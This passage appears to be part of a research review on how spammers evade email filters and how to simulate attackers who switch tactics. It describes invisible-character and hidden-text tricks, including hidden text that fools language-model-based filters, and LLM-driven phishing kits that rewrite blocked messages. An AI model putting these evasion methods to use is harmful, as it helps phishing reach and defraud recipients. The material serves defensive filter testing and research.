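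The sharpest change in the archive may partly reflect how the spam was collected. The January 2007 release was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Guerra and colleagues think that spammers quickly abandoned whatever was peculiar to 2006. *Is Email Business Dying?* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2014), which covers a longer run of the same archive, attributes a spike in volume in 2006 to a single spam trap. The trap accepted mail to any name at its domain, received more and more spam, most of it duplicates, and went out of service after that year. If the six-release study included this mail, part of the apparent change in tactics came from the loss of the trap. The 2009 release also had an advantage on spam from 2007, because its developers had already seen that spam.

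A trick can also disappear because the people using it stop sending spam. Fawcett mentions that the original "Nigerian money" spam declined quickly after those responsible were arrested. The percentage of archived spam that uses a given trick can therefore change without any sender switching tactics, if one large operation closes and another opens.

Some features of spam come and go several times. In Wang and colleagues' data, the share of spam containing HTML pages peaked in 2003, 2007 and 2009, with low points in 2006 and 2008. They suggest that new spamming strategies, better filters and new legislation may have contributed to a swing in spam volume during 2002, but they can't separate the effects of these factors.

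Filters probably cause some of these declines. The same pattern followed five releases in a row, and spammers have an obvious motive to remove a feature that gets their messages blocked. But the archives don't show how large the effect is, or what the senders who dropped a trick used instead.

### How quickly spam changes

Many spam tactics take years to fade, whatever the cause. Guerra and colleagues sorted the messages into four groups according to which filter releases caught them. The table shows the percentage of each group that each release caught. These rates are lower than they would be in real use because the blacklists were off.

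| Group | Share of archive (%) | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by most releases | 41 | 57 | 79 | 83 | 88 | 98 | 97 |
| Caught by the two newest | 36 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 22 | 100 | 99 |
| Caught by the newest only | 12 | 18 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Mostly missed by all | 11 | 17 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 33 | 0 |

The second group became the most common kind of spam around 2004, and the 2007 release was the first to detect it reliably. In 2010 it still made up almost half of all spam. The first group made up about another 20%, and even the oldest release caught most of it. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders were using old bulk-mail software or still believed that old tricks worked. The tricks may still have worked, since not every recipient had an up-to-date filter.

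Sullivan (2004) had already argued in *The Myth of Spam Volatility* that spam changes slowly. He applied principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into a few, to the SpamAssassin results for 2,500 messages. According to Guerra and colleagues, a component that stayed constant over time captured 70% of the information in the results, and another that changed captured 16%.

The spam came from the personal collection of Juntunen (2004), who told the developers of the SpamBayes filter that it held about 12,000 messages, everything he had received since late 2000. He was replying to a warning that spam even a week old might be out of date for testing. His collection is decent evidence that the warning was exaggerated, but one person's mail is a narrow sample. The method also can't detect a change that SpamAssassin has no rule for. For example, a spammer could replace half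 the words in a message with synonyms and still match the same rules.

A public rule can also stay useful for a long time. jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) follows one that checks for a particular format in the marker separating the parts of a message. It matched 17.5% of a large spam collection from January 2004 to May 2005 and no legitimate mail. This isn't a typical case, because the rule was chosen to show that a very successful one can last, after the developers had been debating whether to keep rules secret. Recipients also don't see the marker, and a spammer may not have known that the software was producing it.

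Other researchers had the opposite impression. *The game goes on* (2006), a talk at the Virus Bulletin security conference, calls spam perhaps one of the most rapidly changing forms of communication. Its examples include text disguised with HTML and messages placed entirely inside randomised images, which leave a text filter with no text to analyse. A student project, *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, found that SpamAssassin's effectiveness stayed about the same over two years, while both the filter and the spam changed.

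These accounts are compatible if a minority of spammers change quickly and the rest hardly change. Suppose 95% of spam uses old tricks, and a filter catches all of it. The other 5% uses a new trick every month, and half of it gets through. An archive would look almost static, but every message that reached an inbox would come from the senders who switch. So slow change across the whole archive is only mildly reassuring to an operator.

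### Invisible characters in a phishing campaign

An archive rarely shows whether two messages came from the same sender. In a phishing campaign that Microsoft (2026) described in September, however, the company could link the emails to one sender by their web domains and mailing service. The emails offered business loans and credit lines. For about three months, they contained invisible characters inside words such as "funding", which is an encoding-level perturbation.

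Microsoft found the campaign by accident. It was searching email for hidden instructions to AI assistants, and these can use the same characters that the spammers had put inside words. The search flagged about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. The campaign peaked on February 26 at 2.37 million such messages. Weekday volumes had fallen by roughly 80% by late March, and the trick almost disappeared after May 15.

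The campaign began before the trick and continued without it. This is much better evidence of switching than a falling percentage in an archive, because it concerns what appears to be one operation, but it doesn't show why the sender switched. Microsoft says that more than 99% of the messages were flagged by checks that didn't rely on detecting the invisible characters, such as sender and link reputation. If so, the trick made little difference to delivery at Microsoft, and the sender may have dropped it because it was useless rather than because a filter had learned to detect it. The trick may have worked better at other email providers.

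ActiveCampaign, the legitimate marketing service that carried the emails, told Microsoft that its moderation system judges a message the same way with or without invisible characters, and treats heavy use of them as suspicious. Both companies have an interest in saying that their systems worked. Even if Microsoft's figure is right, 1% of the messages sent on February 9 would be about 13,000, and Microsoft doesn't report how many reached an inbox.

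The characters made the campaign easier to find because they are very rare in ordinary email. Microsoft mainly had to correct the first version of its search for three emojis, the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which are encoded with the same characters.

### Hidden text in retail phishing

While the loan campaign was giving up invisible characters, other senders were using word insertion. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million phishing emails since April that promised rewards, points or gift cards. The emails contained hidden harmless text, such as random stories and project notes, with words like "puppy" and "training". This is the attack that Wittel and Wu tested in 2004, with the added text hidden from the recipient.

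Barracuda also describes hidden text inserted inside a suspicious word or phrase, which breaks it up for the filter much as a misspelling would. One hiding method can therefore produce perturbations from two families, and a sender can use both in the same message without switching.

According to Barracuda, the old trick of hiding text in an email works again because some filters based on language models process the source code without distinguishing the parts the recipient can see. Xakep, a Russian security magazine, adds that traditional email protection mostly recognises hidden text, while some AI tools don't. That would give spammers a good reason to return to a trick from the early 2000s, since some new filters lack a defence that the old ones had.

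The evidence for this explanation is thin. Barracuda sells email protection and doesn't report how many of the messages got past any filter, AI-based or not. *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026) also describes text salting as an old technique with a new target, but it relies on Barracuda's figures and a comment from its analyst. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, separately reports that hidden text is widespread in malicious email, and it published on the subject in January and March 2025. This supports the claim that the technique is common, though Cisco is also a vendor. Neither company shows what the senders did before, so the million emails are evidence that the tactic was revived but don't show that any particular sender switched to it.

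### Software that rewrites blocked messages

Some criminals now sell software that automatically revises messages that a filter catches. According to TechRadar's *While attackers use AI to create better phishing lures* (November 2026), researchers at the security company Varonis found a phishing kit called TheMailer, which sellers have advertised on an underground forum since March for $3,000 to $6,000. The kit sends test messages, and if one lands in the spam folder, it uses a commercial language model to change the text and tries again. It can also prepare different versions for different email providers.

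Lowd and Meek's attacker used the same kind of feedback but needed thousands of test messages. A language model can change much more than one word at a time, so each of the kit's attempts may be more useful.

TheMailer may be a switching attacker, but TechRadar doesn't report what the model changes after a failure, how many attempts it needs or how often it succeeds. Rephrasing the message repeatedly would keep it within one perturbation family, so it would be a switching attacker only if repeated failures led it to try a different kind of change, such as moving from synonyms to hidden text. The report describes what the kit's sellers offer and what Varonis saw in it, which is evidence that the feedback loop exists as a product but not that it gets phishing past filters. One screenshot shows a list of 145,133 email addresses, mostly at Japanese businesses and universities, so someone had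 probably prepared to use the kit.

Earlier kits left more of the work to the operator. TechRadar's *A CRM for cybercriminals* describes SpamGPT, another kit reported by Varonis, which monitors inboxes so that its user can adjust a campaign. According to the email security company Abnormal AI, InboxPrime AI checks a draft for problems such as suspicious keywords and excessive HTML, then suggests corrections before anything is sent. Its user can therefore replace a word without learning whether a real filter would have blocked the original draft. These descriptions also come from vendors, and Kelley, who reported on SpamGPT for Varonis, recommends AI-powered email security as part of the defense.

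### The direction of a switch

None of these archives or campaigns documents a spammer who switched from misspellings to synonyms after a filter began correcting spelling, though a spammer could reasonably do so. In the best-documented switch, the loan campaign began using an encoding-level perturbation and later stopped.

Old spam techniques can also return when a filter drops the rules that caught them. SpamAssassin's 2009 release removed 253 rules and added only 92. Guerra and colleagues noticed that spam best detected by the 2007 release became more common again in 2010, and suggest that spammers may have realised the newer release was weaker against it. Among the messages that most releases missed, the catch rate fell from 33% with the 2007 release to 0% with the 2009 one, and this group had also begun to grow slightly. The increases are small and could have other causes, but they fit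 Barracuda's account that updating a filter can make a technique work again after an earlier version had blocked it.

Switching from character changes to word changes is therefore one of several possible paths. A simulated spammer who could only move from misspellings to synonyms could not reproduce either of the large campaigns of 2026, one of which used invisible characters and the other hidden text.

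## How people change an email when a filter gives them feedback

Spam archives show the messages senders sent but not what they learned between attempts. Ke and colleagues recorded both by paying people to edit spam until it got past a filter. They call it the first human-subject study of this kind of evasion, and it gives unusually direct evidence about which changes people try.

### The task and the pay

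The researchers recruited 265 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small online jobs. Each person passed a short English test, read a tutorial and completed one or two tasks, for a total of 482. In each task, the participant saw one of ten spam or phishing emails and had 20 chances to submit an edited version. After each attempt, they learned whether the filter had blocked it and, if not, how many points out of 100 it earned for staying close to the original.

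The participants couldn't see the filter, which was a Naive Bayes classifier with about 91% accuracy on ordinary email. It checked only for the 500 words whose frequencies differed most between spam and legitimate mail. In some randomly chosen tasks, the filter also reversed 10% of its classifications.

The researchers measured closeness with one of two cost functions, again chosen at random and hidden from the participant. S1 is Lowd and Meek's count of words added and removed, including only the 500 words on the filter's list. S2 is Li and Vorobeychik's version, which doesn't count swaps between equivalent words, here WordNet synonyms or variants that differ by one or two characters. Both weight every word equally. The table shows both costs for the prize message, assuming that "prize" and "meeting" are on the filter's list.

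| Change | Cost under S1 | Cost under S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Misspell "prize" as "prizze" | 1 | 0 |
| Replace "prize" with "award", if "award" is not on the list | 1 | 0 |
| Replace "prize" with "award", if "award" is on the list | 2 | 0 |
| Delete "prize" | 1 | 1 |
| Add "meeting" | 1 | 1 |

Neither function penalises a participant for adding or deleting unrelated words outside the list, so someone could turn much of the email into nonsense without lowering their score. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the edited email would still work as spam.

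An email that got through with cost *c* earned this score:

$$r=100\,e^{-1.5c}$$

A blocked email scored zero. Each task paid $1 plus 4 cents for each point of the participant's best score, for a total of $1 to $5. The published scoring formula seems to omit a step, presumably some scaling of the cost. If costs are whole numbers, the only possible scores are 100, 22, 5 and so on, but the paper's example screen shows a score of 57, which requires a cost of about 0.37. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the first five submissions were only practice or could count toward the pay.

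### What random verdicts did to the participants

The ordinary filter blocked 77% of submissions, and the noisy one, which randomly reversed 10% of verdicts, blocked 82%. The five-point gap probably understates how much worse the emails sent to the noisy filter were, because noise alone should have lowered the block rate. Most submissions were bad enough to block, so random reversals turn more blocks into passes than passes into blocks. If the participants facing the noisy filter had written equally good emails, it would have blocked about 72% of them (90% of the 77%, plus 10% of the other 23%). If the 82% counts the verdicts that participants saw, the underlying filter must have rejected about 90% of what they wrote.

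Ke and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to the submissions in the noisy tasks. It estimates the probability *p* that the filter blocks a submission:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=-1.53+3.11x_1+0.38x_2-0.39x_3+7.85x_4$$

Here *x*₁ is 1 if the filter reversed its verdict on the previous submission, *x*₂ is the number of earlier reversals, *x*₃ is the submission number and *x*₄ is the share of the original email's words that are on the filter's list. Each further submission cuts the odds of a block by about a third, as participants learn. Each earlier reversal raises the odds by nearly half, roughly cancelling the effect of one further submission. A reversal on the previous submission multiplies the odds by 22.

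The reversals were random, so more skilled participants were no more likely to get them. The result is therefore good evidence that misleading feedback caused later failures. Most reversals were probably false successes. A participant who sees a bad email get through has good reason to submit a similar one, which the filter then blocks.

The size of the coefficient is harder to believe. Multiplying the odds by 22 would raise an 82% chance of a block to 99%, but a filter that reverses a tenth of its verdicts can't block more than about 90% of submissions on average. Unless the regression predicts the verdict before any reversal, a simulator shouldn't use the coefficient directly.

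The researchers recommend adding a small amount of noise to real filters but warn that it reduces accuracy. Noise of 10% would be intolerable because the filter would block about one legitimate message in ten. The participants could have exploited the noise by resubmitting the original email, which carried no penalty. Twenty tries would have given an 88% chance of at least one perfect score, but few participants would have had a reason to try this because they didn't know the filter was noisy.

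### Filter coverage and discouragement

Participants found some of the ten emails much harder to disguise than others. They scored lower on emails with a larger share of words on the filter's list. In the regression, raising that share by ten percentage points roughly doubles the odds that the filter blocks the email. Ke and colleagues conclude that developers who cut a filter's list to the most informative words may make evasion easier, as Li and Vorobeychik had found in simulations.

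This evidence is weaker than it looks from the regression's small error margins. The list had 500 words in every task, so coverage varied only because the ten emails did. The emails may also have differed in length, subject or how blatant they were. Running the same email against filters with 100, 500 and 1,000 words would have been a better test.

Success also affected how hard people tried. When a participant's score had just gone up, they spent longer on the next submission and tended to do better on it. After two blocked emails in a row, or two equal scores, they spent less time. The researchers had expected repeated failure to make people stop and think of a better strategy.

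A simulated spammer who searches harder after every block would behave differently from these participants. But the pattern may partly reflect differences between participants, since those who took the task seriously probably both scored higher and spent longer. The random reversals could have separated the two explanations, because they gave some participants a false success by chance, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. The pay may also have mattered, since someone who gave up still got $1, whereas a spammer with no delivered mail gets nothing.

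### Why there were so few synonyms

Participants made about 48 word edits per submission with the ordinary filter and 46 with the noisy one. Roughly half of the edits were substitutions. Synonyms made up less than 3% of all edits, while character substitutions made up more than 45%.

The way the researchers counted edits exaggerates people's preference for misspellings over synonyms, which those two figures put at at least fifteen to one. They class a replacement as a character substitution if it differs from the old word by one or two characters, and many unrelated short English words are that similar. "For" and "you" differ by two letters, so if a participant deletes the first and adds the second while rewriting a sentence, the pair can be counted as a spelling change. The researchers acknowledge that some matches may be incidental.

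The count of synonym replacements, by contrast, can be too low, because it includes only pairs of words that WordNet lists as synonyms. If a participant changes "act now" to "we look forward to your reply", the change is counted as several unrelated deletions and additions, even though the participant has replaced suspicious wording with something milder. Some of the other half of the edits may be rewrites like this.

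More than 22% of the two-character substitutions produced something that isn't in the dictionary, which is the best evidence of deliberate misspelling. The paper doesn't report this share for one-character substitutions, but if it is the same, clear misspellings were about 10% of all edits. That is more than three times the figure for synonyms, so misspellings probably did outnumber synonyms, though by much less than fifteen to one.

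The scoring gave participants little reason to avoid synonyms. S2 has no penalty for either kind of change, and S1 adds an extra penalty for a synonym only if it is also on the filter's list. However, misspelling was safer against this particular filter, because a synonym may be on the list and may even be a stronger sign of spam. Participants also had no recipient who might be put off by careless spelling.

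Effort probably explains much of this. Anyone can add a letter to "prize" in a second, but finding a replacement that fits the sentence takes thought. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 Mechanical Turk workers to alter film reviews until a neural network misclassified a positive review as negative, or the reverse. The workers could only replace individual words and saw the network's response after each round of changes.

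The workers fooled the network with 86% of the reviews when they could ignore meaning and grammar, but with only 49% when they had to preserve both. Successful attempts took an average of 10.9 queries, far fewer than some automated attacks need. The final task, which required at least 15 rounds of changes to each of four reviews, still took an average of 111 minutes, though a few very slow workers probably inflated that figure. According to other people's ratings, only 58% of the successful reviews still expressed the original opinion.

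People can evade a classifier with word substitutions, but it takes time and often spoils the message. The times come from film reviews and a network that was harder to evade than a 500-word filter, so they don't carry over to spam. The results still help explain why someone earning at most $5 would try a misspelling first.

Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, examined which words these workers chose. A replaced word was typically about 1.8 times as common as its substitute, compared with 4 to 12 times for four automated attacks. The workers' substitutes were also closer in meaning to the original words than those of three of the four attacks. A simulator that picks obscure words from a thesaurus, like the early program that changed "go" to "locomote", therefore imitates people poorly.

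### A synthetic attacker fitted to the data

Ke and colleagues used their records to build a program that imitates a participant. It works on a list of 500 yes-or-no entries, one for each word the filter checks, and never writes an actual email. Each simulated task runs as follows:

1. The program starts with the entries for the original email.
2. For each of the 500 words, a separate support vector machine predicts whether the participant will add or remove that word in the next submission. Its inputs come from the previous two submissions, the participant's demographic details, the previous score and whether the filter blocked the earlier attempts.
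3. For each word that the program expects the participant to delete, another support vector machine predicts whether they will put a substitute in its place. The program assumes that the substitute isn't on the filter's list.
4. The program makes all the predicted changes, and the resulting entries are the next submission. It then uses the new verdict and score to predict the one after that.

The predictions were more than 97% accurate in cross-validation, which tests a model on data not used to fit it. High accuracy is easier to reach here because most of the 500 words don't change from one submission to the next. Even if all 48 edits in an average submission involved these words, always predicting "no change" would be right about 90% of the time.

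The researchers say this accuracy isn't enough, so they also checked whether the program reproduced the experiment's results. The table compares average scores, which they rescaled so that each email's lowest score is 10 and its highest is 100.

| Filter and cost function | Participants | Synthetic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, S1 | 24.0 | 28.6 |
| Ordinary filter, S2 | 30.1 | 31.6 |
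| Noisy filter, S1 | 20.0 | 20.5 |
| Noisy filter, S2 | 20.6 | 21.1 |

The program gets the order of the four conditions right and comes within about half a point of the participants' scores for the noisy filter. The paper also reports that the program's average scores rise and fall over the 20 submissions almost exactly as the participants' do. The program is less accurate on the sizes of the effects. Noise lowered the participants' average by 6.6 points but the program's by 9.2. With the ordinary filter, forgiving substitutions raised the participants' scores by 6.0 points and the program's by 3.0.

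Even the participants' 6.0-point gain doesn't prove that they evaded the filter more skilfully under S2. The same email can never cost more under S2 than under S1, so some of the gain is automatic. Oddly, the gain almost vanished with the noisy filter. The researchers note that participants used fewer substitutions with that filter, 47% of edits instead of 52%, but the drop seems too small to explain this.

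The program predicts whether a participant will replace "prize" but not whether the replacement will be "prizze" or "award", so its output can't show an attacker switching from one perturbation family to the other. The paper also doesn't test the program on new emails or a different filter, so it is unclear whether the fitted behaviour holds outside this experiment.

### How far the results apply to spammers

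The participants weren't spammers. Ke and colleagues say that spammers would have been ideal subjects but that recruiting enough of them was infeasible. Rajivan and Gonzalez (2018), who studied incentives and creativity in phishing, also describe a severe lack of research on the psychology of cybercriminals. An experienced spammer would know more tricks than someone given a short tutorial, and would rarely get an exact score seconds after each attempt.

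The experiment also assumed that evasion is mostly manual work, which was reasonable in 2016. Language models have since made rewriting cheap. Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, had GPT-3.5 rephrase old spam for 0.17 cents per email. Of 137 rewritten messages with most of their headers removed, 73.7% got past SpamAssassin. Replacing suspicious words one at a time from a prepared list got none through. With the original headers in place, only 9.4% of the rewritten messages got through, so much of the success depended on removing headers. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a cost of 0.2 to 0.4 cents to generate a targeted phishing email.

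At those prices, saving effort is no longer a reason to prefer misspellings. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* that language models wrote more than half of the spam in their data by April 2025. According to Columbia Engineering, Hao said that attackers mainly use the models to reduce typos and grammatical errors, not to change their strategy. If so, many spammers are now removing the kind of error that the experiment's participants added on purpose.

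The experiment's most important limit here is that the filter never changed. It never corrected misspellings, so participants had no need to give them up, and we can't tell from the 3% figure what they would have done if misspellings had stopped working. Adding a spelling normaliser after the tenth submission would have shown how many participants switched to synonyms, and after how many blocked attempts.

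## How to simulate an attacker who switches

Paying people to attack a filter through several updates would be slow and expensive, so it makes sense to simulate the attacker with a program. The program that Ke and colleagues fitted to their data can't simulate an attacker who switches tactics, because it doesn't choose between misspellings and synonyms. A tester therefore has to decide what the attacker knows, which messages it may send and how it picks its next tactic, and these decisions can affect the result as much as the filter does.

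### The loop

A basic simulation has seven steps:

1. The tester trains a filter on ordinary spam and legitimate mail, and sets the threshold so that the false positive rate stays below a limit, such as 0.5%.
2. The attacker chooses a perturbation family, based on its history of attempts and results.
3. The attacker takes a spam message, edits it within that family and submits it to the filter.
4. The attacker receives a response, such as "delivered" or "blocked", and adds it to its history. It then returns to step 2, until it has used up its budget for the round, say 100 attempts.
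5. The defender examines spam from the round and may update the filter, for example by installing a normaliser or retraining.
6. The tester checks the updated filter on fresh legitimate mail and readjusts the threshold if the false positive rate is over the limit.
7. The next round begins at step 2, and the attacker keeps its history.

The earlier formula for the attacker's policy allowed one message per round. Here the attacker sends many messages per round and can change families between any two, because a spammer wouldn't wait for the operator's next update before trying something else.

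Without step 6, the defender could stop every attack by lowering the threshold until hardly any mail got through. In step 5, the defender should learn only from spam that an operator could have noticed, such as messages the filter blocked or users reported. A defender who receives every message with a correct label will react faster than a real operator could.

Comparing the simulation with one in which the attacker has to keep its original family shows how much the attacker gains by switching. A run in which the filter never changes shows how much of the attacker's success comes from practice alone.

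### What the attacker sees

Salman and colleagues assume that the attacker can submit messages and see the verdicts but knows nothing about the filter's design, which is a reasonable model of a spammer with test accounts. Some simulations also give the attacker the filter's numerical score, which makes evasion much easier. In the toy filter, replacing "prize" with "award" lowered the score from 7.4 to 4.7, just above the threshold of 4.6. An attacker who sees the score knows that one more synonym will probably be enough. An attacker who sees only "blocked" can't tell that the substitution helped and may stop trying synonyms. The type of feedback can therefore change both which family the attacker chooses and how often the attack succeeds.

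The tester shouldn't tell the attacker when the filter changes or what the change was, since a spammer would have to infer both from failed attempts. Feedback can also arrive late. If the attacker has to send 20 messages before it learns which ones got through, a normaliser installed just before the batch can cause all 20 to be blocked.

### Which edits count

Salman and colleagues describe an attack as a goal (the filter accepts the message), a set of constraints on the edits, and a method of searching for edits that satisfy both. The constraints need particular care when simulating an attacker who switches. If a tester applied Salman and colleagues' limit of one changed character per keyword to every attack family, the attacker could hardly switch to synonyms after the defender added a normaliser.

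Each family therefore needs its own limits on editing and some rules that apply to all of them. The link or phone number has to stay in the message, since the spammer earns nothing without it. The message has to arrive intact, and the recipient has to understand what it offers.

Automatic similarity scores can bias the choice of attack family. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers. Its score multiplies measures of whether the attack succeeded, how well it preserved the meaning, and how similar the new text is to the original, character by character. "Prizze" has much higher character similarity to "prize" than "award" does, so an attacker who maximised the BODEGA score would tend to prefer misspellings, even if recipients found "award" more convincing.

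A score for meaning alone would be fairer, but it isn't enough either. The BODEGA paper warns that successful attacks often leave the text suspiciously malformed or unsuitable for its purpose. It's safest to have people rate a sample of messages from every family in every round, because the attacker's edits will change as the filter does. A message that fails this check should give the attacker no credit, even if the filter lets it through.

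### An invented run

Suppose a filter starts with a catch rate of 40% for spam with character changes and 60% for spam with word substitutions. A delivered message keeps 0.9 of its original value to the spammer after character changes and 0.8 after word substitutions, which weaken the sales pitch a little more. The expected payoff of one attempt in family *k* is:

$$u_k=(1-p_k)\,v_k$$

Here *p*ₖ is the catch rate and *v*ₖ is the remaining value. Character changes yield 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and word substitution yields 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the attacker starts with character changes.

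The operator then installs a normaliser, which raises the catch rate for character changes to 95%. Their payoff falls to 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. Word substitution still has a payoff of 0.32, so the attacker switches to it.

The operator retrains the filter on spam with synonyms, and it now catches 90% of such spam. The expected payoff from synonyms is now only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. That is still better than 0.045, so an attacker with just these two options would keep using synonyms, or give up if each attempt cost more than 0.08. If the attacker can also insert harmless words, with a catch rate of 70% and a remaining value of 0.7, the expected payoff from insertion is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the attacker switches again.

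| Defences in place | Character changes | Word substitution | Word insertion | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.21 | Character changes |
| Normaliser | 0.045 | 0.32 | 0.21 | Word substitution |
| Normaliser and retraining on synonyms | 0.045 | 0.08 | 0.21 | Word insertion |

A test that used only character changes would show the normaliser cutting the attacker's payoff by 92%, but an attacker who switches loses 41%. The first switch hardly depends on the invented value of 0.8, because the attacker gains by switching as long as a delivered message with synonyms keeps more than about 11% of its original value. The effect of the second defence depends much more on the tester's choices, because retraining cuts the attacker's payoff by 34% if the attacker can insert words and by 75% otherwise.

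### Scripts, known payoffs and trial and error

The simplest attacker follows a script. It uses misspellings in the first round, synonyms in the second and hidden text in the third, whatever the results. Filters are easy to compare this way because they all face the same sequence. But a script is a good model of switching only if the tester already knows the order in which spammers switch, and the archives of real spam don't show that order. If the operator defended against synonyms first, the scripted attacker would still switch from misspellings that worked to the synonyms the operator had defended against.

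*EvoMail* (2025) tests an email filter against spam that changes tactics. The filter combines a message's text with information about its sender, links and attachments. The researchers created 60,000 synthetic emails, half of them spam, in three phases. The spam uses familiar keywords and templates in phase 1, Unicode tricks, look-alike characters and changing web domains in phase 2, and AI-written text with forged headers and attachments in phase 3. They trained each filter on phase 1 and updated it on the later phases.

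AUC is the probability that a filter gives a randomly chosen spam message a higher spam score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. The EvoMail filter's AUC fell from 0.964 in phase 1 to 0.945 in phase 2 and 0.917 in phase 3. A BERT filter's AUC fell further, from 0.951 to 0.881.

This is fairly close to a switch from character changes to new wording, but phase 3 would have followed even if every trick from phase 2 had still worked. The headers and attachments changed along with the text, so the new wording may explain little of the fall in AUC.

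The EvoMail researchers also ran a contest in which a "red team" program generates spam and the filter retrains on its failures. The red team tries to maximise this reward:

$$R=w_n\cdot\text{novelty}+w_e\cdot\text{evasion}-w_c\cdot\text{complexity}$$

Novelty is the distance from attacks already in the filter's memory, evasion is how far the filter's spam probability falls below 0.5, and complexity is how far the message has moved from the original. The weights *w* add up to 1. Rewarding novelty encourages the attacker to try new tactics. Over ten iterations, the filter's F1 score, which combines its catch rate with the accuracy of its spam verdicts, rose from 0.78 to nearly 0.89.

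The paper doesn't list which tactics the red team used in each iteration, so it's unclear whether the team switched families of tactics. One of the methods relies on the filter's internal gradients, which a spammer wouldn't have. The reward's only check that the new message would still work as spam is the penalty for moving too far from the original.

A second kind of attacker knows every catch rate and message value and always picks the family with the highest payoff, as in the invented run. It switches families on its first attempt after an update. No spammer is this well informed, but the rule helps estimate how badly a filter could do in a single round against someone who uses one family at a time.

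A bandit rule drops the assumption that the attacker knows the payoffs. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler facing several machines has to find out which pays best while still playing. The attacker keeps an estimate *Q*ₖ of each family's payoff and updates it after every attempt that uses the family:

$$Q_k\leftarrow Q_k+\alpha\,(r-Q_k)$$

Here *r* is the payoff the attacker has just received, and the step size α determines how quickly older payoffs lose weight. The attacker usually picks the family with the highest estimate. It picks a family at random in, say, one attempt out of ten, in case another family has become better.

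Simple bandit rules give all past results equal weight, which works well when payoffs never change, but a filter update changes them. Suppose the attacker has made 100 attempts with character changes at an average payoff of 0.54, and already knows that synonyms have an average payoff of 0.32. Once the filter adds the normaliser, the attacker needs about 80 more attempts with character changes before their average falls below 0.32. A constant step size of 0.1, which gives recent results more weight, typically reduces this to about six attempts.

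The faster rule can also make the attacker switch because of bad luck. If the attacker's estimate starts at 0.54, five blocks in a row are enough. Such a run happens 77% of the time once the normaliser is in place, but also 1% of the time without it.

Random exploration takes many attempts when there are many options. If the attacker chooses at random among three families in one of every ten attempts, each family gets only about three random tries per 100 attempts. If the filter catches 70% of spam with inserted words, there is a 34% chance that all three random tries of word insertion fail. Allowing combinations makes this worse because four families can be combined in 15 ways, counting each family on its own.

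*Whetstones* (Luo, 2026) mentions MAB-Malware, a program that used a bandit algorithm to choose among changes to malicious software. It targeted a single detector that didn't respond to the attacks, so it didn't have to deal with changing payoffs.

### Reinforcement learning

A bandit can't plan ahead. As an earlier example showed, a spammer who alternates between misspellings and synonyms can get through every time if the filter blocks only the family used in the previous round. A bandit can't learn to alternate because it only compares the average payoffs of the two families.

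Reinforcement learning can find such a strategy, because its estimates depend on the attacker's situation *s* as well as its action *a*. A common version, Q-learning, uses this update:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *s'* is the situation after the action, and γ sets the weight given to later payoffs. For a switching attacker, *s* could be the last family it used and its most recent results, and *a* would be the family it uses next.

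*Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) describes XARELLO, a program that uses Q-learning to attack misinformation classifiers. At each step, XARELLO replaces one token with one of 20 candidates suggested by BERT. It earns a reward of 1 if the classifier changes its verdict. Otherwise, the reward is how far the classifier's probability moved towards the opposite verdict. XARELLO trains on a set of texts for 20 passes. In each pass, it gets five tries at each text, with up to five replacements per try. It then stops learning and attacks about 400 new texts.

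Practice helped a lot on short texts. In a fact-checking task, XARELLO fooled a BERT classifier on 99.5% of the texts, with an average of 7.4 queries. Without practice, it fooled the classifier on 86.2%, with an average of 74.1 queries. On long news articles, practice raised its success rate only from 56.0% to 58.3%.

The 7.4 queries don't include those used for practice. For the fact-checking task, 20 passes over 3,200 texts take between 320,000 and 1.6 million queries, depending on how quickly each try succeeds. XARELLO would have to attack between 4,800 and 24,000 texts before practice saved any queries overall, and the classifier would have to stay the same throughout. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) notes that this approach might not be possible if the operator updates the classifier frequently, which is the situation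 a switching attacker faces.

XARELLO's replacements can produce both misspellings and new words, but the program doesn't choose between perturbation families. When Przybyła and colleagues examined 67 successful attacks on a propaganda classifier, they found that it relied heavily on replacing fragments of words, such as turning "vocations" into "vassations". It also replaced emotional wording with vaguer words, but around half of these replacements were ungrammatical. A spam simulation that used XARELLO for editing would need a strict validity check.

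A tester could instead use reinforcement learning only to choose the family and leave the editing to other software. The simulated attacker would probably still need hundreds of rounds, each with its own filter updates, to learn a good policy. By then it would have far more experience of one operator than any real spammer has. This is fine for finding a defence's worst case but not for predicting what will happen next month.

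### Language models that revise their strategy

A tester can also give a language model the history of attempts and ask it what to try next. The model's training already covers a lot about spam, so it may need few attempts, and it can suggest tactics that the tester didn't list. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) uses two language-model agents to rewrite false claims until a misinformation detector accepts them. It avoids reinforcement learning because that method needs frequent, informative rewards and uses a query for every training step. Commercial services often limit queries and charge for each one.

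A language model can simulate an attacker well only if it will write spam and chooses its tactics based on which messages get through the filter. A model that switches from misspellings to synonyms may be copying descriptions of spammers in its training data. The tester can check this by giving it false results. If the model still drops misspellings after being told that 90% of them got through, it isn't responding to the results.

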